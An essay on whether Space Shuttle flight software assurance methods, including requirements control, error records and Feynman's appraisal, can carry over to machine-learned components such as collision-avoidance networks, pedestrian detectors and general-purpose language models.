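# Can Space Shuttle Software Assurance Be Reproduced for Machine-Learned Systems?

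## Shuttle flight software, Apollo software and learned components

The Space Shuttle was a reusable crewed spacecraft that NASA flew from 1981 to 2011. It depended on computers more than any spacecraft before it, and the people who wrote its flight software became known for how few errors they let through to flight. Their methods are a form of assurance, which is the work and evidence that justify confidence that a system will behave acceptably, before anyone uses it. These methods were developed for programs that people wrote line by line. Engineers now also want to use learned components, parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions, in aircraft, cars and medical devices, where a failure can kill. Whether the Shuttle methods work for such components depends a good deal on the kind of component.

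### The Shuttle's flight software

Every connection between the Shuttle pilot's stick and the surfaces that steered the vehicle was electrical and passed through a computer, so the crew could not have flown it without working computers (Tomayko, *Computers in Spaceflight*, 1988). The main program in those computers was the Primary Avionics Software System, or PASS, which IBM wrote and maintained under contract to NASA. Its duties included throttling the main engines, firing the small jets that turned the vehicle in orbit, and supplying guidance for the landing (National Research Council, *Statistical Software Engineering*, 1996). Carlow, writing from inside IBM in *Architecture of the Space Shuttle Primary Avionics Software System*, adds that PASS also monitored the other equipment on board, alerted the crew when something looked abnormal, and checked out the vehicle on the ground.

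During ascent and descent, four computers each ran an identical copy of PASS. Whenever the program took in data, sent out a command or moved from one process to another, each computer sent a short code to the others and waited up to four milliseconds for theirs. Carlow puts the rate at about 350 exchanges a second. If one computer's code was late or wrong, the others ignored that computer from then on, and the crew switched it off. NASA left the shutdown to the crew so that a fault in the shared program could never switch off all four computers.

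Four copies of the program protect against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the program, because identical copies given identical data will make the same mistake at the same moment. For that case NASA carried a fifth computer with a smaller program, which the aerospace company Rockwell wrote separately and which could do enough to reach orbit or come home. No crew had needed it by the time of the National Research Council's account. John Garman, a NASA software manager, told Tomayko that the backup had probably done more harm than good, partly because it took some of the pressure off the PASS programmers. The backup could not make PASS itself correct, so confidence in PASS had to come mostly from work that people did on the ground.

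PASS contained about 420,000 lines of HAL/S, a programming language designed for spacecraft control, with built-in statements for vector arithmetic and for scheduling tasks by priority. The full program needed roughly 500,000 words of memory (a word is the unit in which a computer stores a number or an instruction), but each flight computer had room for only about 106,000. IBM therefore divided the program into eight loads for different phases and functions, and the crew called up each new load from tape at a quiet moment.

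A further 1.4 million lines of code, used only on the ground, built and tested the flight program, simulated the vehicle and kept track of the program's versions. The National Research Council holds that this code had to meet the same standard as the flight code, since a faulty tool can hide an error or introduce one. In June 1983, days before the seventh Shuttle flight, an IBM employee found a bug in the latest version of the compiler that translates HAL/S code into machine instructions. Programmers had already used that version on more than 200 flight modules, and they had to check every one before launch.

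PASS also kept changing as NASA revised its requirements for the Shuttle. IBM delivered the changes in major releases called operational increments. Any version that flew in the mid-1990s combined unchanged code from the first flights with code written for the latest release, and about 275 people maintained the software.

Much of NASA's approach came from Apollo, the programme that first landed people on the Moon, in 1969. Apollo's guidance program was tiny compared with the Shuttle's software. Each lunar mission carried two guidance computers, and according to American Scientist's *Moonshot Computing* (2019), each held 36,864 words of read-only memory for the program and 2,048 words for working data, about 70 kilobytes in total. Eyles (2004), in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, a memoir by one of the programmers, recalls that the complete program fitted into a single printed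 listing about six inches thick, so anyone chasing a bug knew the answer was in there. The read-only part was core rope. A wire threaded through a small magnetic ring stood for a 1 and a ring without a wire for a 0, as IEEE Spectrum's *Software as Hardware* describes it, and factory workers wove the pattern by hand. A NASA design guide notes that such fixed memory guarantees the same program in testing and in flight, but requires the program to be settled well in advance. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory, later renamed the Draper Laboratory, wrote the software, and Johnson and Giller (1971), in *MIT's Role in Project Apollo*, record that every flight had its own set. The same laboratory then wrote the document that taught NASA and the Shuttle contractors how to state software requirements and plan tests. Tomayko finds this ironic, because the laboratory had had so much trouble with Apollo's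 software in the mid-1960s, and suspects that this trouble drove its engineers to study the subject. Some of them had also left to found Intermetrics, the company that wrote the HAL/S compiler.

### One function, built two ways

A small routine from Apollo shows how a conventional program is developed. The software of the lunar module, the craft that landed on the Moon, included a "delta-V monitor" (delta-V means change in velocity), which was meant to detect that the descent engine had failed and send a command to switch the engine off.

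Work of this kind starts from a requirement, which states what the system must achieve in the world, such as that the computer must command the engine off if it fails. Engineers refine the requirement into a specification, which states the required behaviour precisely enough that anyone can judge any output right or wrong. A simplified specification for the monitor could require it to take, every two seconds, the velocity $\Delta v$ gained since the last reading and the time $t$ since ignition, and to send the off command if and only if $t > T$ and $\Delta v < c$. Here $T$ is a grace period that gives the engine time to build up thrust, and $c$ is the smallest gain that a working engine should produce. A programmer turns this into a few lines of code. A tester then feeds in pairs of values for $t$ and $\Delta v$, works out the right answer from the specification, and compares it with the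 program's output.

Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, gives a general definition of correctness. A system $S$ is correct if, whenever the starting conditions $\psi$ hold and $S$ runs, it finishes in a state where the required result $\varphi$ holds. For the monitor, $\psi$ would be that the accelerometers are giving sound readings, and $\varphi$ that the off command has been sent in exactly the cases the rule specifies. Goodloe calls a statement that allows this kind of check an "actionable specification".

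Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specified behaviour is what users need. The monitor's first flight shows why engineers want both. On 22 January 1968 an uncrewed lunar module fired its descent engine in Earth orbit for the first time. A few seconds later the monitor switched the engine off, although nothing was wrong with it. Some published accounts attribute the shutdown to partly pressurised tanks, but Eyles, who looked into it afterwards, traces it to a suspect fuel valve. Because the valve might leak, someone decided shortly before the flight to arm the engine at the moment of ignition instead of several seconds earlier. The propellant then had further to travel, and thrust built up more slowly than the grace period allowed. Nobody told the programmers about the change, which they could have accommodated by altering one number.

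According to that account, the code did exactly what its specification required, but the specification did not match the actual vehicle, so verification alone would have missed the fault. On the Shuttle, NASA checked the code against the specification and the specification against the vehicle in the six to nine months that normally passed between IBM's delivery of a release and its flight. It also ran the software on flight hardware through whole mission scenarios.

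Suppose a team builds the same monitor as a neural network. The team first gathers thousands of records of engine starts, most of them probably simulated, since real failures are rare. Each record holds the last four velocity readings and the time since ignition, with a label $y$ that is 1 if the engine had failed and 0 if it had not. The team then chooses a network in which the five input numbers go to each of eight units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces any negative total with zero. A final unit combines the eight results into one number $p$ between 0 and 1, and the monitor sends the off command when $p$ is above one half. The network has 57 weights, counting the constants. Training sets these weights, and they determine what the network does.

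The team must also choose a training objective, a formula that scores how badly the network is doing. A common choice for a yes-or-no question is the average, over all the records, of

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

which is close to zero when $p$ is near the correct label and grows large when the network is confidently wrong. Training starts from random weights. A computer works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the objective, moves all 57 a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. For the test, the team uses records that it kept out of training. The result is a rate, say three wrong answers in a thousand.

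Nobody writes down $T$ or $c$. The examples replace the rule, which is what Goodloe means by saying that in machine learning "the data is the algorithm". A reviewer who reads the 57 weights will not find the grace period among them. If the valve procedure changes, the team cannot just correct one number. It has to gather records of late-armed starts and retrain the network, which may change every weight, and the earlier test results apply only to the old network. The collection of records and the training program also become as important as ground software was on the Shuttle, because an error in either passes directly into the component.

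The coded monitor failed, and a network trained only on early-armed starts would quite likely have failed too, because its training records did not include the kind of start that occurred in flight. Such a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use is called distribution shift. Both versions would have relied on the same false assumption about how the engine starts, though in the code that assumption was visible in a single number. Because the coded rule still exists, testers can compare the network with it on as many inputs as they like, which they cannot do for many learned components.

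### Three kinds of learned component

That advantage is available only where somebody can write the rule, and learned components differ enormously in this respect.

The engine monitor is a small frozen network, meaning its weights do not change after release, and it has a narrow job. Goodloe's main example of a narrow job with a usable specification is ACAS Xu, a system that warns of possible aircraft collisions and advises how to turn, climb or descend. Engineers can specify what a learned version should do because they already know how to build collision avoidance conventionally. They may still use learning for efficiency. Goodloe suggests that a learned fuel management system might need far less computing power than the conventional program it replaces.

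A perception network takes in camera images or other sensor data and identifies what is there, such as a runway or a pedestrian. Engineers use learning for this task because no conventional method does it well. Goodloe asks what would count as the specification for a network that identifies birds. Engineers can collect many gigabytes of labelled pictures, but nobody knows how to define a picture of a cardinal in terms of the brightness and colour of its pixels. The requirement is clear enough, and people can mostly agree afterwards whether an answer was right, but they have no rule that determines the right answer for every image in advance.

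Even the requirement is hard to specify for a general-purpose model, meaning a large model, such as a language model, that people use for tasks its developer did not list in advance, such as drafting a contract or repairing a program. Goodloe's paper does not cover such models, and its reasoning is hard to apply to them because it starts from a known function in a known vehicle. A developer can freeze a language model's weights as easily as an engine monitor's, but people will still use the model for different tasks, and what counts as a good output will still depend on who is asking and what they plan to do with it. General-purpose models also have billions of weights or more, compared with 57 in the engine monitor.

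People who explain the Shuttle software's record credit some mix of carefully maintained requirements, a program small enough to read, simulation and testing, tracing every error to its cause, strict control of releases, generous funding, stable teams, and review by people independent of the programmers. The argument from missing specifications is that these factors cannot do the same for learned components, because engineers use machine learning precisely where they cannot state the right output in advance, which leaves verification with nothing to check against. The argument from scale is that they cannot do so because modern models have far too many weights for anyone to inspect or prove things about, as engineers could with the Shuttle's code.

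## What the Shuttle's error record shows

The Shuttle's flight software had errors throughout its life, including a few that could have killed a crew, although people sometimes describe it as error-free. Its record is still very good, but anyone who wants to reproduce it needs an accurate account of it.

### One error per version

Fishman (1996), in *They Write the Right Stuff*, a magazine profile of the PASS team, called the software "bug-free" but reported one error in each of the last three versions and 17 in the last eleven. He put the number for a commercial program of similar complexity at 5,000. He also reported that the team found 85 percent of its errors before formal testing began and 99.9 percent before it delivered the program to NASA. If the one error per version is what remained after delivery, the programmers made roughly a thousand errors in each version.

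The comparison with 5,000 is probably too generous to PASS, because a new version was mostly old code. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), in *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, found that releases in the late 1980s and 1990s changed an average of about 45,000 lines, roughly a tenth of the total. Fishman does not explain how he assigned errors to versions. If he counted the errors that each version introduced, which seems likely, then by his own standard a commercial team changing the same amount of code would have left about 540 errors, still hundreds of times as many as PASS had.

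NASA also left some known errors in the program on purpose. Any change to a module might introduce a new error, so NASA often put off correcting a harmless error until it had to change that module for another reason. Zelkowitz and Rus found proposed changes that had stayed open for more than 3,000 days, and concluded that some of the usual measures of finding and repairing defects do not suit this kind of software.

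The caution was justified. In a late release called OI-33, programmers fixed an earlier discrepancy by inserting one data item into a structure that several functions shared. According to NASA, the insertion shifted the data behind it and left three commands where the input-output processor could not reach them. The automatic handover between two antenna systems then failed, and NASA had to issue a patch for two flights. Nobody was in danger, but every check had missed the error. A software problem also stopped the first attempt to launch a Shuttle, on 10 April 1981. Garman wrote, in an article that NASA excerpts, that the crew and technicians tried to start the backup program about 20 minutes before the planned launch but could not.

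### Errors that could have killed a crew

*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) gives a much fuller count. James Orr tested parts of PASS before the first flight, and after the Shuttle retired he published the details of its most dangerous errors so that designers of later spacecraft could learn from them.

Before the first flight, the programme judged 2,764 discrepancy reports to describe real errors. Nobody recorded how many of these were dangerous. Orr estimates about 55, using a ratio from a 1986 analysis in which one in 50 errors in the ascent and entry software could have destroyed the vehicle and its crew. The estimate could be too high, because some of the 2,764 errors were in other parts of the software, or too low, because Orr thinks dangerous errors were probably more common than one in 50 in the early releases.

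After the first flight, the programme graded every error by severity. The worst grade, severity 1, covered any error that could cause loss of control, an explosion or a similar hazard in a situation that the flight rules allowed, however improbable. From 1981 onwards, 17 such errors got into released software. (Fishman's count for eleven versions is also 17, by coincidence.) Six of the severity 1 errors flew in active code. The other eleven never put a crew at risk in flight, either because engineers fixed them first or because they were in dormant code.

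One of the eleven errors came close to affecting a flight. On 26 June 1984 the computers stopped a launch about six seconds before lift-off, after all three main engines had started. Four weeks later engineers noticed that PASS could mistime the "arm" and "fire" commands to the unit that released the solid rocket boosters if two modules ran in the same cycle. Orr puts the chance of that at 1 in 6. The engineers at first expected the unit to cope with the bad timing. A hardware test on 27 August showed that it would not, and NASA delayed the next launch attempt by two days to fix the program.

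The table lists this error with the six that flew, using Orr's figures.

| Found | What would have triggered it | Estimated chance | Flights exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1981 | A third main engine failing about a second after the second | Under 1 in 240 | 1 |
| July 1984 | Two modules running in the same cycle before booster release | 1 in 6 | None (one launch attempt) |
| March 1986 | A second engine failing within 1.5 seconds of a change in fuel supply during an abort | Under 1 in 240 | 24 |
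| April 1986 | The crew typing an invalid actuator number during ascent or entry | About 1 in 1,000 | 14 |
| July 1986 | An abort that reached one flight phase already in a narrow band of speeds | About 1 in 10,000 | 24 |
| October 1986 | A particular hardware fault while the computers were reassigning control of equipment | 1 in 18, if the fault occurred | 17 |
| April 1988 | An engine failing within 40 milliseconds of booster ignition | About 1 in 100,000 | 24 |

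The probabilities in the table are rough and should not be added together. The figure for October 1986 applies only after a hardware fault, while "under 1 in 240" is an upper limit that Orr took from an estimate of how often the main engines would fail catastrophically and the ejection seats would then fail to save the crew. Most of the errors could take effect only after something else had gone badly wrong, often within a second or two, so they could go unnoticed for many flights. The backup computer would have saved the crew in some of these cases, but not in the case of the March 1986 error, which would have left the steering jets without fuel whichever computer was in control.

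Engineers found all 17 severity 1 errors on the ground, ten by running the program and seven by analysing it without running it.

The discoveries cluster after the loss of the Shuttle Challenger and its crew on 28 January 1986. Software did not cause that accident, but the long pause in flights gave NASA and its contractors time to search PASS again, partly by looking for errors similar to those they already knew. On the day of the accident, according to Orr, PASS still contained more than 300 latent errors that people would discover over the next 25 years. If one error in 50 was dangerous, about six of those 300 would have been. The search found five dangerous errors that had already flown, which is roughly consistent with that estimate.

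In the more than 110 flights between September 1988, when flights resumed, and the last landing in 2011, nobody discovered another error of this severity in software that had flown. This does not prove that none remained, since three of the errors in the table had already gone undetected through 24 flights. But the later software had 23 more years of testing and review that could have exposed such an error, so luck alone seems unlikely to explain the result.

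### Why an error count keeps growing

Orr's 300 latent errors also affect how one should read Fishman's figure of one error per version. The number of errors known in a release is lowest on the day of its release and can only rise. If a release contains $N$ latent errors, and people find a fraction $r$ of the remaining ones each year, then after $t$ years they will have found

$$N\left[1-(1-r)^t\right].$$

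If 6 percent of the remaining latent errors were found each year, for example, a release that started with ten would have about 0.6 known errors after one year, 1.7 after three, and 4.6 after ten. About two would still be unknown after 25 years.

Orr's figures allow a partial check on that rate. More than 300 errors were discovered in 25 years, an average of at least 12 a year. If 6 percent of the remaining errors were found each year, that total would imply about 380 latent errors in January 1986, with some 200 still undiscovered when Fishman wrote ten years later. The real number in 1996 was probably lower, because the search after Challenger found many errors sooner than they would otherwise have been found. These totals aren't enough to determine the rate, because nobody knows how many errors were left at the end.

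The same calculation shows that Fishman's error counts give no evidence that the team was getting better, although it may well have been. The last three versions had one error each, while the eight before them had 14 in total, or 1.75 each. But people had had less time to find errors in the newer versions. If the team had released one version a year, each with the same number of latent errors, then at a 6 percent discovery rate about two of the 17 known errors would be expected in the newest three versions. The actual number was three. Fishman separately reports that the group had cut its error rate by 90 percent in ten years, but doesn't explain how anyone measured this.

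Fishman describes regular hours and a calm office, but Orr (2010), in *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy*, identifies 1993 to 1998 as the period when the project had its worst problems with morale and workforce instability.

### The risk from software, and Feynman's appraisal

A count of errors does not measure how likely the software is to kill the crew. NASA assessed that risk with a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of each sequence of events that could destroy the vehicle and combines these estimates. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest assessment to earlier flights, using what the agency had learned in 30 years of operation.

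Orr quotes a 1 in 600 chance that, on the first flight, a flight software error would cause a catastrophic failure during ascent and the ejection seats would then fail to save the crew. By STS-133, one of the last flights, the chance of a catastrophic software error during ascent was 1 in 4,400. The first figure includes the chance that the seats fail, so the chance of the software error alone must have been higher than 1 in 600, and the software must have improved by more than the sevenfold drop suggests.

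Over the same period, the total risk of losing the vehicle and crew fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 90, so software accounted for about 2 percent of the total at both the start and the end. It still ranked seventh among the identified risks on the first flight and sixth by STS-133. These figures are modelled, since 135 flights were too few to measure a risk of 1 in 4,400 directly.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's overall risk barely declined over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after major events such as the losses of Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. Similarly, two years without flights exposed more of the dangerous errors in PASS than almost five years of flying had.

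NASA's engineers and managers disagreed about how reliable the Shuttle was. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Appendix F of the commission's report, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched every day for 300 years and expected to lose one vehicle. Feynman concluded that management exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

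Feynman's main example was the rubber seals in the solid rocket boosters. Hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any erosion. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman took any erosion to mean that the design had failed and that nobody understood why.

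Feynman thought far better of the software. An independent group tested each release with what he called an adversary attitude, as if the group were the programmers' customer. The team treated any error found at that stage as very serious and studied how it had arisen. Feynman reported that the group had found only about six such errors. He cannot have meant errors of every kind. Orr's lists contain six potentially fatal errors found between the first flight and the Challenger accident, and these may be the ones he heard about, but that is a guess.

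Feynman's praise is compatible with Orr's list because Feynman was judging how people responded to evidence of a problem. When the commission published his appendix in June 1986, at least three of the dangerous errors in the table were still undiscovered in software that had flown.

### What "reproduce" could mean

Someone who wants to reproduce this record for a learned component could be aiming for the same process, the same low number of errors, or the same justified confidence before use.

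Reproducing the Shuttle process would require inspections, a separate testing group, approval of every change and records of every error. A company willing to pay could set up most of this around a neural network. But the process is only worth copying for its results, which took time even on the Shuttle. Between 1981 and 1986, IBM's team was already improving its methods, but the software still flew with several potentially fatal errors.

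The Shuttle's "17 errors in eleven versions" has no obvious equivalent for a neural network, although one can compare how often two systems fail in use. The Shuttle programme counted faults, meaning particular places where the code or its requirements were wrong. A fault could remain in PASS for 24 flights without causing a wrong output, and it was gone once programmers had corrected it. In the neural engine monitor, no single weight is the faulty one. Its test gives only a rate of wrong answers on a particular set of records, and a different set could give a different rate.

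Of the possible aims in reproducing the Shuttle's record, the closest to assurance is having the same justified confidence in the software before it is used. According to Fishman, the PASS team's senior technical manager signed a document before every flight certifying that the software would not endanger the Shuttle. Testing alone could not justify that signature. The National Research Council argued that confidence had to rest on a process with a measured record, so that software produced in the same way would have a predictable level of quality. Certifying a learned component would require an equally good reason for confidence, though it might be a different one.

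A network that makes more mistakes than PASS could still deserve confidence if people know what kinds of mistakes it makes and can show that they are harmless in its particular job. A run of successes is not enough to justify confidence. The first 24 Shuttle flights all returned safely, even though seals eroded on some of them and most flew with potentially fatal software errors.

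## Requirements and the argument from missing specifications

The Shuttle's programmers never had a finished set of requirements, and the builders of a learned component usually don't either. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson counts more than 2,000 changes to the requirements between 1975 and the first flight in 1981, or more than one every working day. The changes continued for as long as the Shuttle flew.

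### How the Shuttle programme handled requirements

Control over the changes stayed constant. NASA and its contractors agreed in detail on what the code must do before anyone wrote it. No programmer changed the code without also changing the specification, so, according to Leveson, the two always matched. A small group designed the program's overall structure and the connections between its parts, and made sure everyone else kept to that design. Requirements analysts worked between the engineers who wanted a change and the programmers who would make it, and explained to each side what its choices meant for the other.

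Leveson believes that these arrangements absorbed the changes without much effect on cost or schedule. But a member of the development team recalled in an interview, *shuttle primary computer system*, that constant updating contributed to the schedule problems in the early years, because the team would build software and then rush to add late changes, knowing it would have to find any mistakes in testing.

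Fishman reported that the specifications for the Shuttle software filled 30 volumes and 40,000 pages, or about one page for every ten lines of code. A change that let the Shuttle navigate by GPS affected 6,366 lines and had 2,500 pages of specifications. Di Vito and Roberts (1996), in *Using Formal Methods to Assist in the Requirements Analysis*, put the first phase of the same change at just over 1,000 pages, so Fishman's figure probably includes later phases or other kinds of document. William Pruett, who managed the software project for NASA, told Fishman that the requirements were "almost pseudo-code", meaning they read like an outline of the program.

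Most of those pages therefore held specifications, although the programme called them requirements. Crow and Di Vito (1996), in *Formalizing Space Shuttle Software Requirements*, describe the documents as a mixture of English prose, pseudo-code, tables and flowcharts, heavily biased towards one implementation. Leveson praises the Shuttle programme for separating requirements from design, but Di Vito and Roberts found so much design detail in the documents that it tended to obscure what the software was supposed to achieve.

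Before programmers started on a change, an analyst went through it with a checklist of common types of error and filled in a form for each doubt. The change's author, the analyst, the programmers and the testers then met to discuss the forms, and the change could go ahead only when they had settled every one. The analyst's reading was the weak part, because analysts had no set method and no criterion for deciding when they had finished. One of them called the work "very dependent on the background, intelligence, and perseverance" of whoever did it.

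In 1995 a small team tried something stricter on about 110 pages of the GPS change. The team rewrote them in the language of PVS, a tool that lets a computer check a specification for consistency. Each function took the form

$$M : I \times S \to O \times S$$

where $I$ stands for the inputs, $S$ for the values that the function stores from one cycle to the next, and $O$ for the outputs. For every combination of inputs and stored values, $M$ gives one set of outputs and one set of new stored values, so the author cannot leave a case open without noticing.

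Di Vito and Roberts report that this work exposed 86 problems. Most were small mismatches between parts of the software, such as an output missing from a table. Eleven were more serious, because programmers either could not have implemented the requirement or would have implemented something its author did not intend. People found most of the problems while writing the formal version, before the computer checked anything. For one of the two functions, Crow and Di Vito compared a first pass of this kind with the usual review, which had caught only four of the 30 problems. Later reviews would have caught many of the others, but that is a poor first result for a programme with such a strong reputation.

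### What the argument claims

The argument from missing specifications has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Shuttle-style assurance consists of checking that software conforms to a specification.
2. Engineers use machine learning for functions that nobody can specify.
3. Therefore, when a component is learned, Shuttle-style assurance has nothing to check it against.

Notation from Pai (2025), *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes this more exact. Let $f$ be the function a trained network computes, and $g$ the true function, which gives the right response to every input. The network is correct if $f(x) = g(x)$ for every input $x$ it could receive. Pai notes that $g$ is usually unknown. For the Shuttle's GPS functions, the analysts could write down the equivalent of $g$, which was $M$.

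The premise about Shuttle-style assurance is only half true. Checking that the software conformed to its specification was a large part of the work, but people also spent a great deal of effort checking whether the specification was right, and they didn't need a perfect specification to start with. Conformity was also never sufficient for safety. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because components can interact dangerously. Leveson reports a gap of this kind in the Shuttle programme, where nobody traced the hazards of the whole vehicle to particular software requirements. So even if the rest of the argument succeeds, it rules out verification but leaves other parts of the Shuttle method usable, provided that people can still recognise an error when they see one.

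The premise about learning conflates being unable to write a rule that computes the right output from the input with being unable to judge whether a given output is right. Verification needs only the ability to judge, and people can often judge an output that they could not have computed. For example, a teacher can mark a translation without having a formula for translating. The Shuttle specification both defined how to compute the outputs and provided the standard for judging them, which may be why the difference is easy to miss.

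### Four functions

Some collision-avoidance systems for aircraft store their advice in a large table, and engineers have trained small networks to replace the table. The premise that the specification is missing is false here, because the table gives the right answer for each of its entries. If the table has a million entries, a computer can compare the network with every one. The team still needs a rule for inputs that fall between entries, and it has to decide which disagreements with the table are harmless, since a small network will probably not reproduce every entry. These are ordinary specification problems that the team can settle in writing.

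Suppose a pedestrian detector is required to report every person within 40 metres of the car. As with the pictures of birds, nobody has a rule about pixels for this, but people can nearly always judge from the recording, perhaps with the help of another sensor, whether the detector's answer is right. A written guide can settle awkward cases, such as a face on a poster or a child behind a parked van with one shoe showing. So testers have something to check the detector against, but they have no way to check all possible images at once, since each judgement takes a person's time.

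Some images also do not determine a right answer. On an unlit road, a camera might produce the same black picture whether or not somebody is standing there. In that case $g$ does not exist as a function of the image, so training cannot supply it. The engineers have to change something else, for example by adding another sensor or making the car slow down.

With a medical image classifier, the right answer may not be available for months. Confirming whether a spot on a scan is cancer requires a biopsy or following what happens to the patient, and doctors order biopsies mainly for patients they already suspect have cancer. For many of the others, the best available reference is a doctor's opinion, and another doctor may disagree. The premise is closer to the truth here than it was for the pedestrian detector. Testers can still judge many of the outputs, but those they can judge confidently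 are not a random sample.

The argument applies best to a general assistant. Someone who asks it to repair a program may supply a specification in the form of tests that the program must pass. But someone who asks whether to leave a job supplies no specification, and may not know for years whether the advice was good. The developer trains the model before seeing either request.

Engineers can use conventional methods on some aspects of a component even when nobody can fully specify it. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers at the aviation company Xwing, separates how well a network performs its task from how it runs. A team can require the network to answer within a set time and to give identical outputs for identical inputs, and can verify both requirements with existing methods. These checks are useful, but a detector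 that passes them can still miss an aircraft.

### What engineers use in place of a full specification

The most obvious substitute for a specification is the dataset, in which each labelled example gives the right output for one input. The dataset does not specify what the component should do with any other input, so a program that memorised the labelled images and answered "nothing there" to all others would conform to it perfectly. Gariel and colleagues set the goal that acceptable performance on the test data should imply acceptable performance in use, but the dataset does not guarantee this. They recommend that an independent party collect the test data, or at least that the test images come from different flights than the training images. Aviation authorities have begun to write guidance on the same question.

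The labels can also measure the wrong thing. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of each patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spent far less than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Even a network that matched the cost figures exactly would have made this error. In Shuttle terms, it would have passed verification but failed validation, and more data of the same kind would not have helped.

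A team can instead specify a few properties that the component must have, without trying to specify everything it does. For image networks, a common choice is stability: a slight change to an image should not change the answer. For a particular image $x$ and a small distance $\varepsilon$, this means

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x).$$

The formula is precise, but it does not include $g$, so a detector that reports an empty road for every image satisfies it. Crow and Di Vito also planned to prove properties of the Shuttle's GPS functions, but they would also have had a full definition of each function. For a network that processes images, properties are often the only specification available, and engineers may be unable to write the most valuable ones. Gariel and colleagues, for example, consider it difficult or impossible to specify formally that a network should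 perform well regardless of the weather. Properties are much more useful when the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, because engineers can then write a rule such as "never advise a descent towards an aircraft close below".

Stating the operating domain, the conditions under which the component may be used, makes the problem smaller. For an aircraft detector, Gariel and colleagues would have the developer list every external condition that might matter, including location, weather, time of day and traffic, and how often each should occur. The developer can then set limits on errors in particular situations, such as when another aircraft is very close. The list covers where the component has to work but not what the correct output is, so it has to be combined with labelled data. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten conditions with five values each give almost ten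 million, and no team will collect images for all of them.

Once a team has stated how often each input should occur, it can replace correctness everywhere with a limit on the probability of failure. Pai defines this as

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \ne g(x)]\,\Pr(x),$$

which adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. Pai's example is a system that warns a taxiing crew when the aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The safety assessment allows missed signs to cause a failure on 4 flights in 10,000. Since an average flight passes two such signs, the component may miss about 2 in 10,000. It looks at 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if enough of them show it.

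Suppose, for illustration, that six detections are enough. If the network misses each image with a probability of 12 percent, independently of the others, it will miss at least seven of the 12 images about 1.6 times in 10,000, which meets the target. A network that often misses single images can therefore still be good enough for a demanding job. But the misses may not be independent, because if fog hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network misses all 12 images with a probability of 12 percent and otherwise misses none, so it misses 1,200 signs in 10,000. A requirement of this kind has to cover how failures cluster as well as how common they are, and to write it the team needs to know something about what causes them.

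Human performance is another possible reference, and it seems a natural one for medical images. If specialists miss 10 tumours in 100 and the classifier misses 8, the classifier is better on average, but the average doesn't show which tumours each misses. Doctors might reasonably refuse a classifier if three of its eight misses were tumours that any student would have seen. The comparison can also put the doctors at a disadvantage. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, recalls visiting a chemical plant that had moved its operators into a central control room. The move gave them less control than expected, because experienced operators had been noticing trouble from smells and sounds as they walked around. Doctors who see only the scan lose similar information, such as how the patient looks and what the patient has told them. "At least as good as a person" is therefore a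 weaker standard than it sounds, unless the person is tested under normal working conditions.

Developers of language models have gone back to writing text. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, both long documents in ordinary English about how the models should behave. They contain some firm prohibitions and rules about whose instructions take priority when they conflict. A tester can check a model against these rules, at least in clear cases. Most of what a model does falls outside them, where the documents rely on judgement about what is helpful, honest or harmful. Two careful readers can disagree about whether an answer there conforms, so for much of a model's behaviour these documents work more like a statement of requirements than a specification.

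Experts can misread ordinary language even when the subject is narrow. Shaw retells a case that Leveson published in 1986, about a computer that controlled a chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was supposed to leave all "controlled variables" as they were. The engineers meant the reactor's temperature and pressure. The programmers took the phrase to mean the values that the program set, such as the position of the valve that let in the catalyst. A fault occurred just after the valve had opened, the program left it open, and the reactor overheated. If experts can read that phrase in two ways, it would be surprising if "avoid unnecessary harm" had one meaning across all the uses of a general assistant.

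Behaviour documents are also less closely tied to the product than Shuttle specifications were. The Shuttle's programmers changed the code and the specification together and could point to the lines that implemented a given paragraph. A developer can edit a behaviour document quickly, but, as with the neural engine monitor, the edit doesn't change the product until somebody retrains the model and tests it again.

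### Whether conventional software is better off

One reply to the argument is that conventional software also fails mostly because of errors in its requirements, so a missing specification is a more severe form of a familiar problem. Di Vito and Roberts report this pattern for the Shuttle, where most of the problems people encountered in using the software came from errors in the requirements rather than in design or code. People made more errors at the requirements stage, and reviews caught a smaller share of them. Apollo's engine monitor failed in the same way when it shut down a working engine while conforming to its specification.

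The reply is weaker than it seems. Requirements errors may have dominated on the Shuttle partly because the programme was so good at removing coding errors. Its programmers could compare the code with a specification, and they did so until few discrepancies were left. A learned component is exposed to the same mistakes about what the system should do, and it can also depart from what its developers intended on inputs they have not tested.

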